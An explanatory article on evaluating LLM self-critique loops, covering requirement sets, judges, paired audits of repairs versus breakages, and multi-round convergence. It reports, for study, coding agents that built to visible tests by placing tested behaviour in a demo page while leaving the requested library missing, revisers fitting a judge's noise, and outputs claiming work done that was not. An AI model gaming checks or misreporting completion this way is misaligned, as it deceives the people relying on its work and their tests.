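# Measuring whether self-critique loops remove defects: reflection and revision tested against fixed requirements

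## What is a self-critique loop, and what would make one reliable?

In a self-critique loop, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants) drafts a piece of work, criticises the draft and revises it, repeating the last two steps until some rule stops it. The work may be a program, a research brief or an email. The model needs no further training, and a developer can build a simple loop from three prompts and a counter. AI companies now also sell the procedure ready-made. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes one such service, in which the customer writes down what finished work looks like and the system revises until a grader accepts the result or the permitted rounds run out (three by default, twenty at most).

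A large part of the appeal of self-critique loops is that people also revise their drafts, mostly for the better. It is still disputed whether a model's second version is better than its first in a way that someone other than the model could confirm. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on models that revise without outside help as mixed, with gains that depend on the task.

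### One loop on a small program

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the paper that gave the self-critique loop its usual form, gives the example of writing a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N.

To sum the numbers from 1 to N, the model's draft starts at zero and adds each number in turn. A second prompt has the same model critique the draft, and the resulting feedback is that the code is slow because it uses brute force, with a recommendation to use the formula N(N+1)/2. A third prompt gives the model the task, the draft and the critique, and the model writes a one-line function that uses the formula. Madaan and colleagues allow the loop to stop either after a number of rounds fixed in advance or on a signal that the model writes into its own feedback, such as a score. A second critique would presumably include no complaint about speed, and the loop would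 end.

The second program is faster, but for N = −5 it returns 10, while the first returns 0 because there is nothing to add. This difference may not matter, since nobody asked about negative numbers, but it does matter if the function is part of a billing system where a negative count can occur. Comparing the two programs is therefore not enough to decide which is better, because the answer depends on what the function was for.

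This is why a loop needs a **requirement set**, a list of conditions the work must meet, written before the loop starts and left unchanged while it runs. Suppose the person who ordered the function required it to return the right total for every N from 1 upward, not to slow down in proportion to N, and to return 0 for any N below 1. A **defect** is a requirement in the set that the current version does not meet. The draft has one defect, its speed, and the revision also has one, its behaviour below zero, so the loop has replaced one defect with another. If the set did not include the condition about numbers below 1, the same revision would have removed the only defect.

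A **judge** also has to decide whether a version meets a requirement. The judge may be a program, a test suite, a person or a model. For the function, a few test inputs and a stopwatch would be enough. Judges make mistakes, and the one that matters most for a loop is false acceptance, which means deciding that the work meets a requirement when it does not.

### Unaided and guided revision

Nobody ran either version of the function in that example. The model criticized its own code only by reading it, so this was **unaided revision**, which means revision with no tests, tools, answer key or outside feedback. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction. In guided revision, the critique draws on something outside the model, such as a failed test, a web page, or a comment from a person or another model.

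*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's service, includes the full record of a guided loop. The task was to write a one-page brief on the economics of public fast-charging stations for electric cars in the United States, covering seven topics. The grader was the same model as the writer, but it started each time with an empty context window (the text a model has in front of it), so it could not see the writer's reasoning. It had a checklist defining what counted as covering each topic, and it opened every cited web page to look for the quoted words.

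The first draft passed on five of the seven topics. It discussed demand charges, the fees a utility bills for peak power, without giving a figure. It also cited a news site for a charging company's net loss, although the checklist required the company's own report to the US securities regulator. The writer's first revision added a figure of $20 per kilowatt and replaced the news article with a document from the regulator's website. The grader rejected that document, which was a press release the company had filed as an exhibit. The second revision cited data from the annual report. The grader then passed all seven topics, and the loop stopped about 13 minutes after it began.

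Even so, one of those passes looks like a false acceptance. The checklist required the loss from the company's *most recent* annual or quarterly report. The run dates from May 2026, but the grader accepted the loss for 2024. Listed American companies report every quarter, so newer reports almost certainly existed, yet the grader didn't mention this in any of its three rounds. It was reliable on the things it looked up, such as whether a quotation appeared on a page, but it seems never to have checked for a later report.

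The distinction between unaided and guided revision matters a great deal for judging whether a model can be left to check its own work where no test exists. A guided loop can improve the work even if the model found no mistakes itself, because a test or web page may have revealed them. Someone who only wants a better brief can ignore the distinction.

Some cases are hard to classify as unaided or guided revision. Revision is still unaided if the prompt lists the requirements, because the list doesn't show whether the draft meets them. Tests that the model writes and a computer runs do count as guidance, because the results give the model information it didn't have, even though it chose what to test. An answer key gives the strongest guidance, but outside an experiment, anyone who has the key doesn't need the loop.

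A different process, often given the same name, happens inside reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models frequently reach an answer in that text and then go back over it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls everything after the first candidate answer reflection. Reflection resembles unaided revision, but the model delivers no draft along the way, so the candidate answers have to be extracted before they can be checked against a requirement set. Kang and colleagues used a second model to extract them. A reasoning model's "first draft" may therefore already have been through several rounds of reconsideration, and measuring a self-critique loop captures only what the rounds after that draft add. A small gain could mean that the critique is poor, or that the model had already made the useful revisions before it delivered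 the draft.

### Where the method came from

The critique-and-revise step appeared in late 2022 as a way of making training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model requests designed to draw out harmful answers. They then asked it to criticise its answer against a written principle, drawn at random from a list of sixteen, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then notes in its critique that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and finally rewrites the answer to advise against it. The researchers ran a fixed four rounds per request, so they needed no test for when to stop, and then trained a model on the revised answers.

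In March 2023, Madaan and colleagues moved the loop to the time of use. One model filled every role, and its feedback was supposed to name specific phrases and propose a concrete change. Earlier drafts and comments stayed in the prompt so that the model would not repeat its errors. They tested this on seven kinds of task, from dialogue to mathematics, with at most four rounds. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, divided the work among an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a third role that turns a failure into a short written lesson. The lesson goes into a memory, and the actor uses it when it starts the task again. The evaluator varied widely between experiments. It was a hand-written rule or a model for household games, a match against the answer key for questions about Wikipedia articles, and self-written tests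 for programs. Showing that Reflexion works is therefore different from showing that models can correct themselves, though readers at the time could easily have confused the two claims.

Doubts began that autumn, when Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the reported gains depended on an answer key. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that other gains were measured against needlessly weak first drafts.

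### Four abilities that can fail separately

Much of the early work tested whether the final answer was better than the first. Later researchers divided that question into parts, in different ways. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested correction on its own by telling models where the mistake was. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) distinguishes between noticing that an error exists, locating it and correcting it. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the ability to correct wrong answers from the ability to keep right ones. Together with the work on stopping, these divisions suggest four things a reliable loop has to do.

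A reliable loop has to find defects, so each critique must name the requirements the draft fails. The critic of the summing function missed a defect because it considered speed but never tried a negative number. A critique must also avoid objecting to requirements the draft meets, since a false alarm invites an unnecessary edit. Finally, it has to locate the fault, because "something is wrong with the sources" doesn't help much when the draft has six sources.

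A reliable loop has to fix the defects it finds, and a revision can fail to do this even when the critique is correct and specific. In the first revision of the charging brief, the critique identified the need for a company report from the regulator's website, but the writer retrieved a press release from the same site. Sometimes the writer isn't competent enough at the task, and then no improvement in the critique will help.

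A reliable self-critique loop has to leave sound parts of a draft alone. Revisers commonly rewrite the whole text, so each round could break requirements the draft already met. In one example, a formula that sped up a function also changed its output for negative inputs. Good drafts are most at risk because they have few defects to fix and already meet many requirements that a revision could break.

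A reliable loop also has to stop at the right time. Stopping too early leaves defects in place, while continuing too long costs money and gives the reviser more chances to make the work worse. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat stopping as a decision problem in which the expected improvement from another round has to justify the cost of running the model again. They say that how to make this decision well is still poorly understood. A model's output may also state that work is finished when it was never done, and this reporting failure needs to be measured separately.

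### What a rising score leaves open

Many loops have the model grade each version, but a rise from 6 to 9 is weak evidence for any of the four abilities. A defect that the critic overlooks doesn't lower the grade before or after the revision, so the rise doesn't show what the critic missed. Acting on a mistaken complaint raises the grade just as a real repair would. If the critic checks only whether the writer dealt with its last complaint, damage to a sound part doesn't lower the grade. A loop that stops once the grade passes 8 will produce finished work with grades above 8, regardless of the work's quality.

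Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, put the problem into a short formula. Let Q be the share of versions that are truly valid, f the judge's rate of false acceptance, and r its rate of false rejection. The share of versions that the judge accepts is then

A = Q(1 − r) + (1 − Q)f.

In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 drafts are valid. The judge accepts 90% of the valid drafts and 20% of the faulty ones, for a total of 54 + 8 = 62. After a round of revision, only 50 are valid. The judge still accepts 90% of those, but it now accepts half of the faulty drafts because they read more smoothly, for a total of 45 + 25 = 70. Acceptances have risen by eight even though there are ten fewer valid drafts.

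The formula also shows when A and Q can diverge. If f and r stay constant, and the judge accepts valid work more readily than faulty work, A can rise only when Q rises. A becomes an unreliable guide to Q when the error rates shift between rounds, or when the judge was hardly better than chance to begin with. Revision could shift the error rates because the reviser writes each new version in answer to the judge's objections and may learn to satisfy the judge without satisfying the requirement. Wu and colleagues describe this as repair that has degenerated into fitting the judge's noise.

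Running the critic in a fresh context window, as Anthropic's service does, keeps the writer's reasoning from influencing the critique. But the critic is still the same model, and Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader's default failure is to approve everything. Checking whether its scores are reliable requires comparing them with an independent judge's verdicts on both the drafts and the revisions, using the same set of requirements.

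## How do you write requirements that stay fixed while the model revises?

Most people don't give a model a list of requirements. They write something like "send the tenants a short, friendly note about the water being off on Tuesday." Readers could disagree about whether a note meets this request, and the same reader could change her mind between the first version and the third.

Suppose the property manager behind that request also gives the model a fact sheet about the shut-off. The request could then become this requirement set:

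1. The note gives the date, Tuesday 12 May.
2. It gives the hours, 9 a.m. to 1 p.m.
3. It says that the shut-off affects Building B.
4. It gives the phone number for tenants who need water for medical reasons.
5. It has no more than 120 words.
6. It makes no claim about the works that is missing from the fact sheet.

"Short" is now defined by a number, 120, which is a bit arbitrary, but the manager can dispute it before anyone has written a draft. Item 2 states the correct hours because a note with the wrong hours would satisfy an item that only required "the hours." *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of wrong answers that pass because of such loose wording.

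The request doesn't mention item 4, but a competent manager would expect it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit requirement and gives the example of a walking tour for the elderly, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them. "Friendly" has no item because a cold note could easily pass the obvious checks, such as including a greeting. Qualities like this need a different treatment.

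Each item tests one condition. A NASA requirements checklist likewise limits each statement to one thought and rules out phrases such as "as appropriate". In a self-critique loop, combining conditions can also hide changes between drafts. If items 1 and 2 were a single item, a draft with only the date would fail it, and so would a revision that added the hours but dropped the date. The record would show no change, although the model had made one repair and one new mistake.

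Single conditions also leave a grader less to interpret. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) tested this by having a model grade each item five times. The model gave the same verdict every time for 98 of 100 items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for 91 of 100 written by the weaker Qwen3-32B. These figures measure only consistency, so the verdicts could still be wrong.

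### Who should write the list

The model under test should not write its own requirements. A model that leaves the medical phone number out of the note will probably leave it out of the requirements too, so the note will pass despite the omission.

Coding agents, models that write and run programs with little supervision, often write the tests they use to judge their own work. *FeatureArc* (2026) compared the agents' tests with a hidden suite while the agents added features to software in stages. In 73.8% of the stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden suite's tests of the new feature, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so passing its own tests was very weak evidence that an agent's work would pass the hidden ones.

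Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in model-written checklists. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer to the other. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no items for each task from the instruction alone. Five methods of generating checklists with a model recovered 26% to 54% of the human items. When seven models were given the human lists in place of their own, their agreement with the human preferences rose by 22 to 28 points.

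One user had asked how much 120,000 in savings would bring in over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human's list required the answer to point out the missing rate. The model's list checked only the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% beat one that asked for the rate.

These results partly reflect the use of human judgement as the standard, since a generated item that matches no human item may still be sensible. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may write better lists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a poor model-written list can be worse than having none. But in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, all seven models judged better with their own list than without one.

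A reasonable compromise is to have another model propose requirements and a person edit them. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners used a tool that suggested criteria. Eight liked the suggestions, and they typically deleted some and added one or two of their own.

### Programs, test suites and checklists

The easiest requirements to hold fixed are those a short program can check, such as the word limit in item 5. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark made up of 25 types of such instructions. Many models soon scored above 80%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) then introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%, which suggests that developers had trained their models too closely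 on the old types. In one part of IFBench, which resembles guided revision, the model answers a request and then has to rewrite the answer to meet a stated constraint.

A program can check only requirements that can be written as code. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy such constraints, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice, where a model can follow the rule but write a bad recipe.

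Test suites do the same job for software, but they are less objective than they look. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because the original benchmark had tests that could reject correct fixes, and task descriptions that could be read several ways when the tests accepted only one. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that flaws remained, and the company recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited that benchmark and found roughly 30% of the tasks flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

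A test suite can also be correct but incomplete. *SWE-Gate* (2026) took 644 repairs that had passed the usual functional tests and ran further tests based on constraints from code review. The agents' instructions included those constraints, but 221 of the repairs (34.3%) failed the further tests.

Checklists, often called rubrics, can cover content that no program can check. InFoBench, as described in *LIFT* (2026), breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the *RefineBench* checklists specifically to measure revision. The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, taken from sources such as the California bar exam and South Korean university essay tests. Its checklists average 9.9 items, with a maximum of 23.

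Some lists came from the institutions that set the questions. For most problems, the researchers gave three models the question and a reference answer, asked for items that could apply to any response, and corrected the results by hand. GPT-4.1 then graded each reference answer against its list, and the researchers deleted the 1.1% of items that the reference answers failed. Finally, experts with doctorates examined the lists for 100 problems and judged 821 of 854 items (96.1%) appropriate. The rate was lowest in engineering, at 89.1%.

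Both checks covered only items already on a list, so neither could reveal a missing item. The 1.1% is also less reassuring than it looks, because the models wrote the items from the same reference answers that were later tested against them. GPT-4.1 helped to write the lists, filtered them, graded the responses and was among the 34 models tested. A smaller project can easily separate these roles.

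### Two scores from one list

If an output meets k of the n items on its list, the share of items met is k/n. The **full-pass rate** is the share of outputs that meet every item on their list. It can be much lower than the average share of items met. If a model meets each of ten items with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it meets all ten with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

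On RefineBench, first drafts by Gemini 2.5 Pro met 72.5% of checklist items but earned a full pass, meaning every item was met, on only 29.5% of problems. If items failed independently at that rate, about 4% of ten-item checklists would get a full pass. The actual figure is higher because the failures are concentrated in some of the problems. Whether revision appears to help can also depend on the score used. After five rounds, this model's full-pass rate was slightly higher, but the share of items it met was slightly lower.

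The full-pass rate better suits someone who plans to use the work without repairing it, but a single bad item can block a pass. Up to 33% of the RefineBench lists that the experts examined could contain an item they thought inappropriate.

The share of items has the opposite problem, because trivial items can outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. An answer that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing outscores one that correctly gives Paris.

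Their remedy is to have a model compare the items two at a time and pick the more important one. The model compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it holds in both. For each pair, the method enters a fixed ratio α in a table if one item wins, or 1 if they tie. It then computes the weights that best fit all the ratios together (the principal eigenvector of the table). Suppose α is 3 and the Paris list has three items, with the correct city beating the two stylistic items and those two tied. The weights are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The correct answer without decoration scores 0.6 and the decorated wrong one 0.4, whereas equal weights would give 0.33 and 0.67. The calculation uses only the request and the list, so the weights can be final before the first draft.

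Human weights are not necessarily better. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, report that 10 of 48 expert-written lists tended to give more weight to the less essential items. Five expert personas generated by GPT-5.5 judged which items were essential, so some of the disagreement may be the model's error. More convincingly, the paper also calculates that an answer that failed only the lightest essential item would keep 95% of its score on average. For a loop, it seems safest to mark the essential items in advance and report the share of answers that meet all of them, alongside the result for the whole list.

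Overlapping items also distort the share by counting one fault several times. Lee and colleagues found little overlap when they measured how much wording the items shared. Yet one of their statistics problems has an item requiring logically valid justifications and another forbidding circular reasoning. A circular proof fails both, so a revision that fixed it would appear to repair two defects. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) avoids this by instructing experts to include each fact in only one item.

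### What to hide from the model

A model that can't see the list of requirements has to work out from the brief what its draft lacks, while one that can see the list has to compare the draft with stated conditions and comply. Both abilities are useful, but a result for one is a poor predictor of the other. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to write whole software projects from a description. When the agents could see the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of projects that passed every test from 3 to 18.

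Showing agents the requirements can also narrow what they build. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rebuild a data table as a library that other programs could call. In six runs without access to the 222 tests, the agents produced real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In twelve more runs, the agents could run the tests while they worked and see each test's name and result, but not its code. In eleven of those runs, the agents used the tests and passed 221 or 222.

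In seven of those eleven, however, the agent had put some or all of the tested behaviour into the demonstration page that the tests ran on, where no other program could use it. The matching library code was unused or missing. When Ma and colleagues disabled the unused code, the scores stayed the same. The brief had asked for reusable parts, but no test checked for them. This was a single task, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

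Hidden items can catch this. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) split its tests into a visible set and a hidden set. Between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed a hidden one. In one set-up, all 55 first drafts passed the visible tests, but five failed the hidden tests. The loop revised nothing because no visible test had failed, so extra rounds would not have helped.

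For the tenants' note, the manager might show the model items 1, 2, 3 and 5 and hide items 4 and 6. That is fair because the phone number is on the fact sheet, but it would be unfair to hide an item that depends on information the model never received. In software, this problem occurs when a hidden test calls a function by a name that isn't in the brief. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that leaving tests from earlier tasks in view raised scores by 4 to 5 points, partly because they revealed names and conventions that the next task relied on. The brief should supply such names. An item also stops being hidden once a critique mentions it, so the judge's verdicts on hidden items must be kept out of the loop.

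### Freezing the list and changing it later

The list of requirements should be final before the model writes the first draft to be evaluated. Zhang and colleagues' annotators wrote theirs without looking at any output, which keeps an author from shaping items around a draft she already likes. But people often don't know what they want until they have seen a draft that gets it wrong.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, nine practitioners graded a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted new criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first failed any output with an entry that was not a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most entries were. The paper calls this **criteria drift**. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people who had read outputs tended to add criteria about formatting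 and readability. The study does not establish whether such changes reflect a better understanding of the task or a reaction to those particular outputs.

Drift is especially damaging in a loop because a grader who reads the versions in order may apply a more lenient rule to the third than to the first. One practitioner advised having everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. The property manager could read 20 notes about other repairs, correct her list, freeze it, and leave those notes out of the measurement.

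Sometimes a frozen list turns out to be wrong. Say the first draft of the note has 140 words and no phone number, so it meets four of the six items. The revision adds the number, reaches 145 words and meets five. The manager then decides that the 120-word limit was too strict and raises it to 150, so the revision meets all six. Under the new limit the draft would have met five items, so the loop repaired one defect, not the two you would count by comparing the revision's new score with the draft's old one.

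The new list therefore needs its own version number, with the date and reason for the change. The judge has to rescore every earlier draft against the new list, so someone has to save the drafts. The old scores stay on file under the old version. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents software for checklist grading, keeps this kind of record by tying its main stored results to the software release that produced them and not applying later changes to them.

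Rescoring is enough only when the changed item was hidden from the model. If the model could see the old limit of 120 words, it may have cut something useful to get near it, so the manager has to rerun the whole loop with the new list.

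## How do you count the defects a revision removes and the ones it adds?

A frozen list and a saved draft let you score two versions of the same work against the same conditions, but the difference between their totals shows only the net change. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had models answer the 1,319 school-level word problems in the GSM8K benchmark and then revise their answers unaided. OLMo-3-7B got 533 problems right both before and after revising, and no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, because it repaired 27 answers and broke 31.

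### The paired audit

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, describes a remedy called a paired audit. The auditor scores every item before the revision and again after it, under one rule, and keeps the two scores side by side. Each item then falls into one of four cells. Suppose a batch of drafts has 200 requirements in all and meets 150 of them:

| | Met after revision | Unmet after revision | Total |
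|---|---|---|---|
| Met in the draft | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Unmet in the draft | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 155 | 45 | 200 |

The **correction rate**, c, is the share of unmet requirements that the revision repairs, here 20 of 50, or 0.40. The **corruption rate**, γ, is the share of met requirements that it breaks, here 15 of 150, or 0.10. If the drafts have no defects, c is undefined, and if they have very few, one lucky repair can change it a lot.

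A rise in the total from 150 to 155 shows only that repairs exceeded new faults by five. The number of repairs could be anything from 5 to 50. Many published results give only such totals, including those of Huang and colleagues, which Reitich uses to show how far the counts of repairs and new faults can be narrowed down.

Reitich sets four conditions for a valid audit. The same items must be scored before and after revision, and the same yes-or-no rule must apply to both versions. The revision step must be fully specified, including the model, the instruction and any material the model sees. Both scores must record whether the output itself is right. A model that reads a draft and replies "correct" or "incorrect" hasn't changed the draft, so comparing its reply with the truth measures how well it judges drafts and gives neither c nor γ.

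Smaller decisions also affect the counts. Zhang scores an answer as wrong if the grading program can't read it, and keeps it in the total. OLMo gave 18 unreadable answers the first time and 13 the second, so dropping them would have meant comparing slightly different sets of problems. Phi's reasoning hit a length limit on 650 first attempts and 546 second attempts, so some of its 27 repairs may come from finishing on the second attempt, not from detecting a mistake.

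An inconsistent judge also creates flips. If 200 requirements keep the same status and the judge gets a random 5% of its verdicts wrong each time, the table will show, on average, nine or ten false repairs and as many false new faults. Scoring the same draft twice estimates this noise.

### When repairs outweigh new faults

Let p0 be the share of items that are right before the revision and p1 the share that are right after it. The second group consists of items that were right and stayed right, plus items that were wrong and became right:

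p1 = p0(1 − γ) + (1 − p0)c.

Subtracting p0 from both sides gives the change in the score:

p1 − p0 = (1 − p0)c − p0γ.

This is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly for any filled-in table. The revision helps if the right-hand side is above zero, which means

c > γp0/(1 − p0).

With 150 of 200 requirements met, p0/(1 − p0) is 3, so a revision raises the total only if c is more than three times γ. Here c is 0.40 and γ is 0.10, and the revision gains five requirements. If the same reviser starts with better drafts, which meet 180 of the 200, it repairs 40% of the 20 defects, or 8, and breaks 10% of the 180 met requirements, or 18. The total falls by 10, to 170, although the reviser's repair and break rates haven't changed. It would have to repair more than 90% of the defects to raise the total. Reitich points out that at a starting share of 95%, p0/(1 − p0) is 19, so a reviser that breaks more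 than one in 19 of the met requirements makes things worse even if it repairs every defect.

Measured rates also show that the net effect of revision depends on how many answers were right at the start. Two of the 29 open-weight models that Zhang tested, both from Meta's 2024 Llama 3.1 family, had the same correction rate, 35.0%, on different tasks. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, broke 19.1% of its right answers on GSM8K. The larger one, with 70 billion, broke only 5.4% of its right answers to yes-or-no reading questions. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose 25.5 points, while the larger one's fell 1.1. The smaller model had started with 17% of its answers right, so it had many wrong answers to correct and few right ones to break. The larger model had started with 89% right, and it corrected 122 answers but broke 159.

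A repair and a new fault often aren't equally important, although everything above treats them as if they were. If someone has already approved a draft, a fault introduced afterwards may not be caught. Zhang's formula for the value of a revision therefore includes a weight for harm. If each new fault counts double, the revision that took the total from 150 to 155 did more harm than good, because its 15 new faults count as 30 against only 20 repairs.

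Anyone using rates from a paper should check their denominators. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports "recovery" and "regression" as shares of all questions. For the table above, those figures would be 10% and 7.5%, and their difference is the change in the score. The figures are valid, but using them as c and γ in the break-even condition would predict a loss for a revision that made a gain.

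### Why the rates don't belong to a model

Reitich's experiments with small open-weight models are a good argument against reading c and γ as measures of a model's skill. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 answered 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems correctly. When it solved the same problems again with another model's worked solutions in its prompt, those of Mistral, its accuracy fell to 67.4%. When Reitich reversed the roles, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% alone to 85.2% with Llama's solutions.

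| Model solving the problems | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

Neither model reviewed its own work, so this was not self-critique, but the accounting is the same. The identity also helps separate the effect of the starting score from that of the rates, since both changed at once. With Llama's rates and Mistral's low starting score, the identity predicts a gain of about 16 points, whereas Llama actually lost 16. With Mistral's rates and Llama's high starting score, it predicts a gain of about 8. So the starting score determined whether Llama's rates produced a gain or a loss, but Mistral's rates were also much better, presumably because Mistral was copying from a stronger solver.

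In a second experiment, Reitich kept the model the same and changed only the prompt. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 short Python tasks, and 357 of them passed their tests. The model then revised those 357. When the prompt contained only the task and the program, revision broke 28 of them (γ = 0.08). Adding material that Mistral had written to help raised the number to 100 (γ = 0.28). Of those 100, 83 had still passed after revision without the material, while only 11 programs broke without it and still passed with it.

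Every program in that test was already correct, so the test can't show whether the help would have repaired any of the 603 failing ones. To offset the 72 extra breakages, revision with the help would have to repair at least 72 more of those programs than revision without it. That is possible, but a developer who looked only at repaired programs would miss the extra breakages.

The wording of the revision prompt also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different prompts for revising the same first answers to the yes-or-no reading questions. Accuracy fell on average under all five, and least under a neutrally worded one. Prompts that pushed models harder to change their answers introduced more errors than they fixed.

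Rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Reitich's arithmetic problems had five levels of nesting, and the rates differed between levels. When the mix stayed the same, rates pooled over all five levels predicted Mistral's accuracy on new problems to within about 0.8 points. For predictions of one level at a time, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level roughly halved it. GSM8K problems aren't labelled by depth, so Reitich tried simple features such as question length, but they hardly helped.

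A better model can have a lower correction rate because its remaining mistakes are harder to fix. In Li's comparison, calculation errors made up 62% of the mistakes of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, but only 22% of those of a stronger DeepSeek model. More of DeepSeek's mistakes came from how it set up the problem, which rechecking the arithmetic doesn't fix.

### What happens over many rounds

Nothing stops the accounting from running again on the revised version. If c and γ stay the same, the share met after the next round is always

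p(next) = c + (1 − c − γ)p(now).

The share stops changing when repairs and new faults cancel out, that is, when (1 − p)c = pγ. Solving for p gives

p = c/(c + γ).

Subtracting this limit from both sides of the equation for p(next) shows that each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − c − γ.

For c = 0.40 and γ = 0.10, the limit is 0.40/0.50, or 80%, and each round halves the distance to it. Drafts that start with 150 of 200 requirements met go to 155, then 157.5, then 158.75, while drafts that start with 180 fall to 170, then 165, then 162.5. Both approach 160, as would drafts with any other starting count. The limit is also the break-even point, since a revision helps exactly when the share of requirements currently met is below c/(c + γ).

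The loop can keep repairing and breaking requirements after the score levels off. At 160 requirements met, it still repairs 16 and breaks 16 others every round. A requirement that the draft met has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of staying met through five rounds. Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models could not reliably recognise their own correct answers and ended up breaking them over repeated rounds.

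Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same result in different symbols. Their "confidence level" CL is the chance that a right answer stays right, so it equals 1 − γ, and their "critique score" CS is c. They write accuracy after t rounds as

Acc_t = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc_0), with Upp = CS/(1 − CL + CS) and α = CL − CS.

Substituting gives Upp = c/(c + γ) and α = 1 − c − γ. "Upp" stands for upper bound, which is slightly misleading because a loop that starts above the limit falls towards it.

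Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict five. They did this for selected pairings of eight models, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo, with eight benchmarks, and the predicted curves were close to the measured ones. In another test, they set the share of correct starting answers to values from 0% to 100%, and Llama 3 8B converged on the same final accuracy each time. But when they prompted the same model with "Are you sure?", its accuracy on GSM8K fell round by round towards a limit below its starting score.

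These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, run in a deliberately simple loop where each round's prompt contained only the question and the model's latest answer. Many loops, including Madaan and colleagues' original, also keep earlier drafts and comments in the prompt, so the model has more context in the third round than in the first.

### When constant rates fail

A more general difficulty is that some defects are harder to repair than others. Suppose 25 of the 50 defects in the first drafts are easy, with an 80% chance of repair each round, and the model can never repair the other 25. The first round repairs 20, so c is 0.40. Leaving new defects aside, 5 easy defects and 25 impossible ones remain. The second round repairs 4 of those 30, so c drops to 0.13, even though the model is as good at repairing each defect as before. The forecast of 80% would then be too high.

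Code repair shows a decline of this kind. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) measured each attempt against the problems still unsolved, which is the right denominator for c. The share solved fell roughly exponentially from one attempt to the next, which the paper attributes to fewer tractable problems being left. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, applied the same kind of measure to 18 models and report that most lost 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. In those loops, c fell even though the models were guided by error messages.

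Shrinking gains alone don't establish that c has fallen, because constant rates also produce them. In the example, the rates were constant and the gains were 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models over four rounds of code repair, and each made its largest gain in the first round (9.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Determining whether c fell requires dividing the number of repairs in each round by the number of defects present when that round began.

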